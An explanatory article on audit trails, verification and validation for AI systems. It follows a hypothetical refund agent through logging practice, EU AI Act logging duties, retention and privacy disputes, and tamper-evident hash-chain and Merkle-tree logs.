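# Audit trails, verification and validation testing for AI systems

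## What audit trails, verification and validation are

An audit trail is a lasting record of what an AI system did, which version of the system was running, and on whose authority it acted. Verification means checking a system against a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Validation means checking whether the system does what its users need under the conditions of real use. Aviation, railways and the nuclear industry developed these practices for machinery whose failure can kill people. They fit AI less easily because several of the older methods assume that somebody wrote the rules the system follows. Most current AI systems are learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data.

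### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent, an AI model that works in a loop, to handle refund requests. The shop's software sends the model a customer's message, instructions, and a list of tools for looking up orders, fetching the courier's tracking data and paying out money. The model first writes some text working towards an answer, called its visible reasoning or chain of thought. It then produces a tool call, a short structured request such as "look up order 4417". The model has no direct access to the database, so ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model continues from there, perhaps requesting the tracking data and then a payment, and the loop ends when it replies to the customer. If the tracking tool returns the entry for somebody else's parcel, that entry stays in the text and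 can affect every later step.

The record of this one run (inputs, visible reasoning, tool calls, results and reply) is a transcript. A log is a time-ordered set of records of events in a system, and it can include events that appear in no transcript, such as an engineer switching the shop to a new model at noon. An audit trail requires the shop to keep its logs and link them so that an outsider can later establish what happened, when, under which version and by whose authority. If a customer complains in March about a refusal in January, the transcript shows the steps the agent took. To find out which refund policy was in force that day and who approved it, an investigator needs links from the transcript to other records, and some reason to believe that nobody has edited those records since.

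*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, and auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes behind it, to undergo one. It distinguishes auditability from explainability, which concerns making a system's decisions understandable to people. An auditor with good logs can, for example, check whether the agent followed the refund policy in 500 sampled cases without knowing how the model's internal arithmetic produced its answers.

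An auditor needs a specification that states what the system must and must not do, precisely enough to check. The shop's specification might require the agent to pay a refund only if the order exists, the customer asks within 30 days of ordering, and the sum does not exceed the price paid. It might also require the agent to refer any claim above $500 to a member of staff. A test team sends the agent 2,000 invented requests. The agent passes verification on this evidence because it pays refunds requested on day 29, refuses those requested on day 31, and refers every claim above $500 to staff.

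Then the shop opens the agent to customers. Much of the furniture is made to order and arrives after six weeks, so the agent refuses refunds to customers who unpack a broken table, exactly as the specification requires. The agent has failed validation because the refund period should have run from delivery. More testing against the written rule would not have exposed the error. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that verification checks whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation checks whether they built the right system.

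In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineer Mary Shaw (2026) distinguishes the actual need from the requirement, which stands in for the need and is written in terms of the world, and from the specification, which describes the machine. Errors can arise in translating the need into a requirement or the requirement into a specification. Shaw retells a case that Nancy Leveson described forty years ago, in which a computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers took "controlled variables" to mean temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean software values, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, so the computer left it open and the reactor overheated.

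A requirement can also be missing. In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an interview on the Embedded podcast, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety since the 1990s, recalled rental scooters that braked hard while moving and threw their riders. He did not remember the exact cause, but guessed that the payment system registered that the rider had not paid and applied the brake, and that no requirement limited how sharply a moving scooter could stop. If a requirement was never written, nobody tests for it. Koopman's general point is that code can be free of defects while its requirements are "outright dangerous".

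Validation therefore has to cover the whole system in its setting, but AI developers have often evaluated only part of it. At a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review of AI evaluations that found most examined the model in isolation. A model's score on a public benchmark doesn't show how well the model will apply the furniture shop's refund policy, use its tools, or deal with customers who have waited six weeks for a table.

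### Where the pairing comes from

Audit trails are usually compared to flight data recorders, which investigators use after an accident or near miss to work out what failed and what the crew and aircraft did next. The University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* describes a proposal to give AI systems the same kind of detailed record, so that analysts can find and correct weaknesses. The proposal would also have companies undergo yearly audits modelled on financial ones.

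Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the same university, had already paired audit trails with testing. *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (Shneiderman, 2020) made 15 recommendations for putting general ethical principles for AI into practice, at the level of software teams, the organisations that employ them, and outside bodies that oversee an industry. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists "audit trails and analysis tools" first among the practices of a reliable team and "verification and validation testing" third. External audits by accounting firms are twelfth, but they depend on the first item because an auditor can later examine only what the team chose to keep. Shneiderman argues that the early effort brings later savings through fewer failures and less damage, although some teams regard these practices as a luxury in such a fast-moving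 field.

Verification and validation have a separate origin, in a way of organising engineering projects that engineers draw as a letter V. The left arm shows descriptions of the system, from general to particular: the requirements, the system specification, then specifications for subsystems, programs and single modules. The source code sits at the point. The right arm shows the tests, from a unit test of one module at the bottom to an acceptance test of the finished product at the top. Each description is paired with the test at the same height. In the version in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016), the four lower pairs are verification, and the top pair, the requirements and the acceptance test, is validation. The links also give traceability, so an engineer can trace any requirement to the test that checks it, or a failed test to the requirement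 at stake.

According to the National Academies, the V model is popular in safety-critical work because it emphasises requirements analysis and rigorous testing. It is meant to find errors early, because errors found late cost far more to fix. If the shop had commissioned a conventional refund program, the requirement at the top of the V might have been that customers with faulty goods get their money back. The 30-day rule would have come below that, and a small function that subtracts one date from another would have been near the bottom. Reviewing the rule against the requirement, with somebody from the workshop present, could have caught the six-week problem before anyone wrote the function.

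### What changes when the behaviour is learned

The refund agent's 30-day rule is a sentence in its instructions, not a function that subtracts dates. What the agent does with that sentence depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which an engineer cannot read like a program. The lower levels of the V test each module against its own specification, but the agent has very few parts that can be specified and tested this way.

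In AI systems that learn from examples, training data partly replaces requirements. Koopman and Wagner wrote in 2016 that the training data for self-driving cars forms the "de facto requirements", and that it is hard to know if these are complete. If the data leaves out a moderately rare case, the car might not behave as its designers expect, and two situations that seem almost the same to a person may not be similar for the model. In 2025 the National Academies took much the same view, describing the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples that is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. A model can also learn an unintended rule from its examples. One system for telling bears from dogs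 relied heavily on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

Outputs can also vary between runs, because a language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random. The same complaint about the same table may get a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. Koopman and Wagner met this problem in robots that plan their routes by generating random candidates and choosing the best. Engineers can sometimes keep the random numbers the same when they test one component, but repeating a test on a whole robot can be practically impossible because the robot is sensitive to its exact starting conditions. A single pass is then weak evidence, so it makes more sense to report how often the system passes.

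Retraining a model can also change behaviour that its developers meant to leave alone, because it adjusts weights that many behaviours share. A new version meant to refuse more politely might also be more willing to pay, so the shop cannot assume that its old test results on payments still hold. When a programmer edits one function in a conventional program, by contrast, colleagues can trace which other parts use it and retest those.

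Conventional software can fail because of a change to data, even when its code stays the same. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that took down 8.5 million Windows systems. In Shaw's paraphrase of the company's first analysis, CrowdStrike had validated its last code release in February and had released only data that night. Shaw objects that data matters as much as code but developers validate it less often. Her objection is stronger for learned systems, because most of their behaviour comes from data.

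Conventional verification can still apply to some of the software around the model. Koopman and Wagner recommend pairing the learned component with a monitor, which is conventional software that implements all the safety requirements and shuts the system down when an output is unsafe. In the shop, the payment tool could refuse any sum above the price of the order, whatever the model requests. Developers could write that rule in a line of code and check it with a unit test. But a monitor works only for rules that somebody can state exactly, so it could not decide whether the damage in a photograph happened before or after delivery.

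### The dispute over the V model

Koopman described the difficulty more bluntly in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment* (May 2024), a talk at a US Department of Transportation workshop. He spoke of "fundamental incompatibilities" between conventional safety engineering and machine learning, and a slide from the talk included the claim that machine learning "breaks the Vee". The argument is that a disciplined design process gives engineers good reason to believe a system is safe before anyone tests it. Tests then confirm or refute that initial belief, which statisticians would call a prior. If training replaces the disciplined process, the prior is weak, and engineers must rely on tests for confidence that used to come partly from the design process.

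In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) respond to the slogan by arguing that learning is only part of the problem. A car on public roads works in what they call an open context, where developers cannot foresee every situation. For example, a pedestrian may step out from between two parked vehicles. If nobody wrote down that parked vehicles can hide people, the car may drive past too fast. That gap in the description of the environment exists whatever technology drives the car. With a learned system, it also appears in the training data, which ought to contain labelled examples of hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues accept that some problems are specific to learned systems, including the opacity of models with up to trillions of interacting parameters and large changes in output after slight changes in input.

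The reply is right about the top of the V. If the furniture shop replaced its agent with a conventional program, new couriers and new kinds of fraud would still turn up, and the written requirements would still have missed them. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, also lists "changing, incompletely defined environments" as a problem for the usual definition of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The reply is weaker about the bottom of the V, because an engineer can usually find the faulty line in a conventional program, correct it and add a test for it, but a learned system has no such line.

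The National Academies would keep the V model but change what goes into it. Designers would begin with a catalogue of scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and specify how much training data each needs and how the data must vary. A separate team would collect its own data for verification and validation. For the refund agent, the catalogue might include late deliveries, gifts, partial damage and customers who lie. The committee concedes that some of the plan's assumptions cannot be checked before deployment, above all that the data vary in every way that will matter in use. Logs are therefore useful for showing which scenarios the catalogue left out, as well as for explaining accidents. The matter remains unsettled. In June 2026 Koopman told a conference that "everyone is struggling" with the safety of AI in physical devices, including how to design for it and evaluate it (James 2026).

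### What a log, a test and a proof can each establish

A log is evidence of what happened, for example that the agent refused a refund on order 4417 and what the tracking tool had returned just before. It cannot show what the agent would have done with a different tracking result, and it contains little about customers who gave up without writing in.

The shop needs tests to answer questions about what the agent would do. A test shows what the agent does in chosen cases, including ones no customer has brought yet. It needs a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. Generalizing from the chosen cases to all the others takes a further argument, usually a statistical one.

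Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The shop could plausibly prove that its payment tool never pays more than the recorded price of an order, whatever text the model produces. The proof would rest on stated assumptions, for example that the software running is the software in the proof, and it would not catch an error in the recorded price. It also could not show that 30 days from the date of order was a bad rule for a shop that takes six weeks to deliver. The shop would have to learn that from its customers or from the people who make the tables.

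## What an AI system's log contains and how long it is kept

The furniture shop's refund agent alternates between model calls and tool calls, and logs each one. Much of the context for a step is lost within weeks unless software records it at the time, because staff correct the order database, managers rewrite the refund instructions, and the model's supplier retires old versions. The shop therefore has to decide in advance which details someone may need in a later dispute.

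### What to record at each step

A record of a model call needs the exact input and output text. The input includes the shop's instructions (the prompt), every earlier result and the customer's message. The record needs the precise model version as well as the product name, since a supplier may use the same name for a newer model. It also needs the prompt version and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. With these details, an investigator can send the same input to the same model again, although the reply may still differ. Some suppliers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the shop can't log the full reasoning.

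A tool call can move money, so its record should show the tool's name, the arguments, the result or error, and whether the surrounding software allowed, blocked or held the call, and under which rule. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes an "action audit trail", in which code wrapped around each tool writes one entry before the call and another after it, or after an error. The second entry is worth the extra space. If the payment service crashes halfway, staff can see from the first entry that the agent asked for $620, and from the missing second entry that they need to check whether the money left. Yu also proposes linking every action to the request that triggered it and storing the agent's reasoning, and lists slower performance as a drawback.

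The state of the environment is harder to capture. A tracking entry may give January 13 as the delivery date today and a corrected date next week, so the log should store the result as the agent received it instead of a pointer to a live database. If the agent edits files, the log needs a snapshot of them before and after each change, or at least an identifier for each version. Even then, the log covers only what the agent looked at. If the courier had posted a warning about damaged parcels on a page the agent never opened, the transcript would not include it.

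Human approvals need their own records. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. It asks instead for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the condition that triggers a review, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, if a shop employee approves 300 refunds in an hour, the log shows 300 approvals that look correct. The shop would notice the hasty reviews only if each record also showed what was on the employee's screen and for how long.

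### How traces and spans link the steps

A busy shop handles many refunds at once, and their records arrive mixed together from several machines. Engineers sort them using spans and traces. A span records one operation, with its name, start time, end time and a set of labelled values. It also carries its own identifier and that of its parent, the span that started it. All the spans of one task form a trace and share a trace identifier. Software can use the parent links to draw the task as a tree, with the customer's request at the root.

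The links between spans are kept when work moves to another machine because the calling program sends the trace and parent identifiers with its request. When the refund agent calls a payment service, that service copies the identifiers onto its own spans. If a service drops them, everything it does afterwards appears as a separate task with no recorded cause.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes conventions so that different companies' tools label these records the same way. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names a model-call span by its operation and model, for example "chat" followed by the model's name. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. It distinguishes an agent that runs behind another service from one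 that runs inside the same program.

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises that the calling agent write the span for the handoff and the sub-agent then write its own model and tool spans under its own name. An investigator can then see which agent requested a payment. If both agents used the name "refund-agent", a mistaken payment request by the sub-agent would look like the calling agent's.

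The generative AI conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's supplier, so a search under the old name can miss newer records. The same release reorganised the chat history because storing each message as a separate event had filled the logs of long conversations with records that engineers found hard to search. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, notes that the conventions now have their own repository but still carry the status "Development". An organisation that keeps logs for years should therefore store the convention version with each record.

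### One refund task, written out

Suppose a customer writes on January 14 that a $620 table, ordered on December 20, has a cracked top, and attaches a photograph. The refund agent uses a sub-agent to examine the picture. The shop requires claims above $500 to go to a member of staff. A shortened log could look like this, with start times only.

| Span | Parent | Start | Operation | Recorded values |
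|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10:02:11 | invoke_agent refund-agent | conversation 88213; deployment D-31 |
| 2 | 1 | 10:02:11 | chat model-a | model version 4.1; prompt version 7; temperature 0.2; full input; output: look up order 4417 |
| 3 | 1 | 10:02:14 | execute_tool look_up_order | order 4417; allowed as read-only; result: $620, ordered December 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 10:02:15 | chat model-a | same versions and settings; full input; output: check the photograph |
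| 5 | 1 | 10:02:17 | invoke_agent photo-checker | photograph P-902; result: crack across the top |
| 6 | 5 | 10:02:18 | chat model-b | model version 2.0; prompt version 3; input: photograph; output: crack across the top |
| 7 | 1 | 10:02:22 | chat model-a | same versions and settings; full input; output: pay $620 on order 4417 |
| 8 | 1 | 10:02:24 | execute_tool pay_refund | order 4417; $620; held because above $500; later paid as payment 55071 |
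| 9 | 8 | 10:02:24 | approval | screen showed order and photograph; employee 19 approved at 10:41:50 |
| 10 | 1 | 10:41:53 | chat model-a | same versions and settings; full input; output: confirmation to the customer |

The names in the fourth column follow the OpenTelemetry pattern, except the name for the approval. The shop has to define that one itself because the published list of agent spans doesn't include approvals. Each row would also carry the trace identifier.

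An outsider can establish from these ten spans that the customer asked on day 25, within the 30-day limit, that the agent requested payment only after the photograph check, and that a named employee approved the payment after 39 minutes. They can't tell from the log whether the employee studied the photograph or whether the crack was there on delivery.

Losing a single field can leave an auditor unable to answer a question that the log would otherwise settle. Without the end time of span 8, the log shows a payment and an approval, but an auditor cannot tell which came first. Without the employee's number in span 9, the auditor cannot tell who approved the payment, and it could have been a temporary worker with authority for only $300. If span 3 lacks its result, an investigator in March has to look up the order date in a database that staff may have since corrected. A missing prompt version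 matters less if the full input is kept, because that text contains the 30-day rule, but the auditor then has no version number to match against the manager's approval of version 7.

If all of span 9 is missing, either nobody approved the refund or the approval screen failed to write its record. The shop can reduce this uncertainty by having the payment tool block any payment without an approval number and log each blocked attempt. A payment with no matching approval span then suggests a gap in the log.

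### The history behind a deployment

The label D-31 in the first span links the refund to the earlier events in which people built, tested and approved that deployment. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a system that keeps these lifecycle events in one chronological trail, from training data to incident response.

The design has three layers. The first consists of emitters, small pieces of code attached to tools engineers already use. An emitter in the training software records when a training run starts, which data and code it uses, and how the model scores. Another in the deployment software records each release, each change of prompt or settings, and each return to an earlier version. People add the decisions that software cannot detect: approvals, attestations (for example, that the company holds a licence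 for its data), and waivers that permit a departure from the normal rules for a stated time or purpose.

The second layer is an append-only store, which accepts new records but does not let anyone edit old ones in normal use. It also links the records so that later changes can be detected. The third layer is an interface where auditors can filter the trail by model, dataset or deployment, put events in order, compare two releases, and export a selection. The store can also log each export, which leaves a record of who looked at what.

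All events share a short set of fields, including an event identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a space for details, and the fields that protect the record. An industry can add its own rules to these shared fields. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring an approval before any deployment is completed, which software could check automatically.

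In the shop's case, D-31 might lead to records of an approval by the head of customer service on January 9, a test on 2,000 invented requests, and a waiver that let the photo-checker go live before anyone had tried it on dark pictures. If a customer later complains about a claim refused over a dark picture, the waiver is probably the most useful record in the trail, but it does not appear in the transcript of the refund task.

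Much of this history belongs to other companies. The shop rents its model, and the supplier is unlikely to hand over its training records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier publish a signed reference to each relevant record, along with a few non-sensitive fields such as the model version and a statement about the tests it passed. An auditor could check that the reference matches the supplier's record without reading the rest of it. This works only as long as the supplier keeps the record.

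The team also wrote a small open-source program that covers part of the design. Its component for live services stores the time each request took, fingerprints of the request and response (short codes calculated from the text), and an optional preview that it can hide by default. If a customer produces a saved copy of the agent's reply, the shop can recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the copy is exact. The shop cannot recover the reply from the fingerprint, so it still needs a fuller log elsewhere, under stricter access rules.

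*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes the overhead as modest but doesn't measure it in processing time, storage or staff hours. It bases that description on a working program and the few lines of code needed to attach it. Two invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing assistant, illustrate how investigators would use the trail. The design looks practical on this evidence, but the evidence doesn't show how much overhead a company with millions of daily requests would face. Ojewale and colleagues also accept that the trail establishes only the order of events, and that people must analyze the causes.

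### How much storage the records need

A rough estimate for the shop can start from an assumed 5,000 refund tasks a day, each with five model calls and four tool calls. Models handle text in fragments called tokens, which average about four characters, or four bytes, in English. The instructions and tool descriptions might come to 4,000 tokens, the customer's message to 200, each model output to 200 and each tool result to 400.

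Each model call receives all the earlier text again, so the input grows from 4,200 tokens in the first call to 4,800 in the second and 6,600 in the fifth. The five inputs total 27,000 tokens and the outputs 1,000, which together take up 112 kilobytes. Ten spans, at one kilobyte each for identifiers, times and settings, bring the task to 122 kilobytes. Over 183 days the shop would collect about 112 gigabytes.

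It could instead store the fixed instructions once per version and each new piece of text once per task. Each task then adds 2,800 tokens and the span data, about 21 kilobytes in total, and six months of logs shrink to 19 gigabytes. If half the customers attach a three-megabyte picture, the pictures would take about 1.4 terabytes, far more than either version of the text.

Storing each addition once, instead of every input in full, saves more space as the task gets longer. If each of *n* model calls adds *a* tokens to the text, storing every input in full takes *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, while storing only the additions takes *a* × *n*. For a coding agent that makes 200 calls and adds 600 tokens at each, the full inputs would fill 48 megabytes and the additions about half a megabyte. However, some agents drop or summarise old text when the input grows too long. A log that stores only additions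 must also record each of these changes, or nobody can reconstruct the model's input.

If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, the shop pays just over two dollars a month to store the full text and about 27 dollars to store the pictures. At this scale, storage cost is therefore a poor reason to log less. Having people or models read the logs costs much more, and the records also expose customers to risks.

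### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but a system the shop used to decide which customers may pay in instalments probably would be. The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation.

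The aai-institute notes in its guide to the Act that the law doesn't say which data to record for most systems. Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Companies with other systems have to work out what to record from the Act's purposes for logging, so two companies could keep very different logs and both claim to comply.

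The Act divides the duty to keep logs between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's text, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and they apply unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

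These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit and employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI that is a product already under EU safety law or a safety component of one. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in the appointment of national authorities.

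The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), but it affects which systems they cover. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, a company that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could run it for years without a duty under the Act to keep logs. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where product law protects people equally well, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

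Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out, and the main one is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. ISO lists it as "under publication", the final production stage, which takes up to seven weeks. The standard describes common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information, for use with a risk management system. Companies will presumably still have to decide from their own risk analysis which events matter.

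The European version, CEN/CLC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), will come later and is listed for publication on June 14, 2027. A companion European standard, EN 18229-1, is the one intended to show compliance with the Act. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft of EN 18229-1 covers how to choose events through risk management, what deployers need to monitor, and what the instructions for use should contain. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further help.

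UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, requires a data recorder and lists the events it must capture. These include switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, the driver overriding the system, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a serious failure. Each entry gives the event, its reason where relevant, the date, and the time to within a second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. A note to the regulation equates 2,500 time stamps with six months of use.

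The car recorder can be that small because its main purpose is to show whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment. It does not need to store camera images, so it may not explain why the car failed to detect a pedestrian. A similar recorder for the refund agent might store only the payment request, the rule that paused it, the employee's approval and the software versions. It would show who authorised the $620 without storing the customer's message, but it would help little in explaining a wrongful refusal.

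### Keeping records and protecting privacy

The shop's full log contains names, addresses, complaints and photographs of people's homes. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. The German privacy-law site datenschutz notizen treats the AI Act's six-month minimum as a baseline for retention schedules, but the Act lets data protection law override that minimum.

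The argument for keeping logs longer is that harm often surfaces late. A customer whom the agent refused in January may complain in August, after a log kept for six months has been deleted, and the customer may need the record more than the shop does. Early deletion can also help a company hide its mistakes. But every stored conversation can leak, and a company may later use it for something the customer never agreed to. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs could also be used to watch workers or users, and they recommend favoring descriptive data over raw text and removing personal details.

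Removing details from a log can remove the evidence of an error. In the earlier example of a tracking tool that returns somebody else's parcel, the evidence is the mismatch between two addresses. Deleting both addresses would hide the error, but if the shop replaces each one with a consistent code, an investigator can still see that they differ. The shop can also set separate retention periods, for example six months for photographs and six years for the amount, the rule and the approver.

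Some business customers sign a zero-retention contract, under which the supplier does not keep their prompts and outputs after returning the response. This protects a hospital or law firm if the supplier has a leak or receives a court order. The customer's own log may then be the only record of what happened, and if the customer keeps none, neither company can investigate a bad answer.

The conflict arose in the copyright case that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI in late 2023. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). She noted that a January hearing had concentrated on the many billions of conversations OpenAI still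 had, but that a later letter from the news companies suggested the number of deleted conversations was also significant.

The newspaper wanted the logs to investigate its claim of copyright violation. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that OpenAI appealed and called the order an "overreach". The newspaper's side has a sound statistical argument. If people who asked ChatGPT for the text of paid articles were more likely to delete their chats, a count based on the billions of surviving chats would be too low, however large the sample. But to address that possibility, the order required OpenAI to keep the private conversations of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI said in June 2025 that the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention arrangements.

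The parties later agreed to end this duty, and the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, released OpenAI from preserving new data as of September 26, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved. Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that it also had to keep data from accounts the *Times* had flagged. Such targeted preservation seems better suited to a copyright dispute, although it can begin only once somebody knows which accounts are relevant.

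The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news companies 20 million user logs with identifying details removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she refused in December to reconsider. She held that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, since identifying details would be removed and a protective order was in place. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These predated a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, so later logs could not have replaced them.

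European regulators can also stop deletion. The Digital Omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to make a company retain all data and documents the office considers necessary to assess whether the systems it supervises comply with the AI Act. A company under such an order would have to suspend its deletion schedule for the affected records. It can do that quickly only if it knows where each log is, what personal data the log contains, and which program will delete it next.

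## Making a log hard to alter unnoticed

Suppose the log shows that employee 19 approved the $620 refund on order 4417, but employee 19 denies approving it. Anybody with an administrator's password could have changed the employee number in that record, and an investigator could not tell from an ordinary log file. Cryptography can make such a change detectable if somebody else holds a short piece of information about the original, although it cannot stop people from changing files they control. Engineers call a log tamper-evident if changes to it can be detected.

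### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a text or file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

A separate hash beside each record would not help much, because a forger could change the record and recalculate its hash. A hash chain therefore includes the previous hash in each new one:

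h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. Ojewale and colleagues' audit store links its records this way. In the table below, a forger changes the second of three records. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| i | Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | payment of $620 held | 7c1e | 7c1e |
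| 2 | employee 19 approves (changed to employee 7) | a94b | 03d8 |
| 3 | payment 55071 goes out | e5f2 | 61c7 |

If the forger changes only the employee's number, a checker who recalculates the second hash gets 03d8 where the log has a94b. Replacing a94b as well moves the mismatch to record 3, whose hash depended on a94b. If the forger also replaces e5f2 with 61c7, the chain has no mismatch. The change can then be detected only by someone who kept a copy of e5f2 that the forger could not alter. A copy of the last hash is enough to protect every record in the log, however long the log is.

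### Keys that the machine erases

The machine that keeps a log may not be able to contact an outsider after every record. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and protects the records such a machine wrote before an intruder took it over. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps.

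The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere start with a shared secret key, A_0. For each record, the machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the newest hash, which nobody can do without the key. The machine then calculates the next key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases the old one. It also encrypts each record with a key derived from the same secret, so an intruder cannot read earlier entries.

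If an intruder takes over the shop's server at 11:00, they can find the current key and calculate all later ones, but they cannot reverse the hash function to recover the key used at 10:41, when the employee approved the refund. They can delete that record but cannot forge a replacement with a valid code. The trusted computer has A_0 and can calculate every key from it, so it will detect the tampering with that record when it next receives the log.

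Schneier and Kelsey note that key erasure cannot protect records written after the takeover, when the intruder controls what the machine writes. Preventing deletion, rather than just detecting it, requires hardware that can write but not erase, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer to do this. A machine with a fast and reliable connection can simply send each record to the trusted computer at once. Most agents run in data centres with such connections, so key erasure is probably more useful for cars, robots and other devices that are often offline.

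Anyone who holds A_0 can also calculate every key and rewrite the whole log. If the shop owns both computers, the scheme protects the shop from intruders but does not protect customers from the shop.

### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that a log's owner may falsify it. In its design, the owner signs and publishes a new summary hash after each record, and outside auditors check that these hashes are consistent with one another.

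A hash chain could provide the summaries, but checking one record against them would be slow. A customer who holds the latest hash and wants proof that the log contains a certain approval would need a hash for every later record. For a record in the middle of a million-record log, those hashes would total about 16 megabytes.

With a Merkle tree, the shop can show that a record is in the log without supplying the whole log. For eight records, the software hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single root. To show that record 3 is in the log, the shop supplies the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The customer hashes record 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, hashing each time, and checks that the final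 hash equals the published root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of about a million (2^20) records therefore contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, compared with as much as 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

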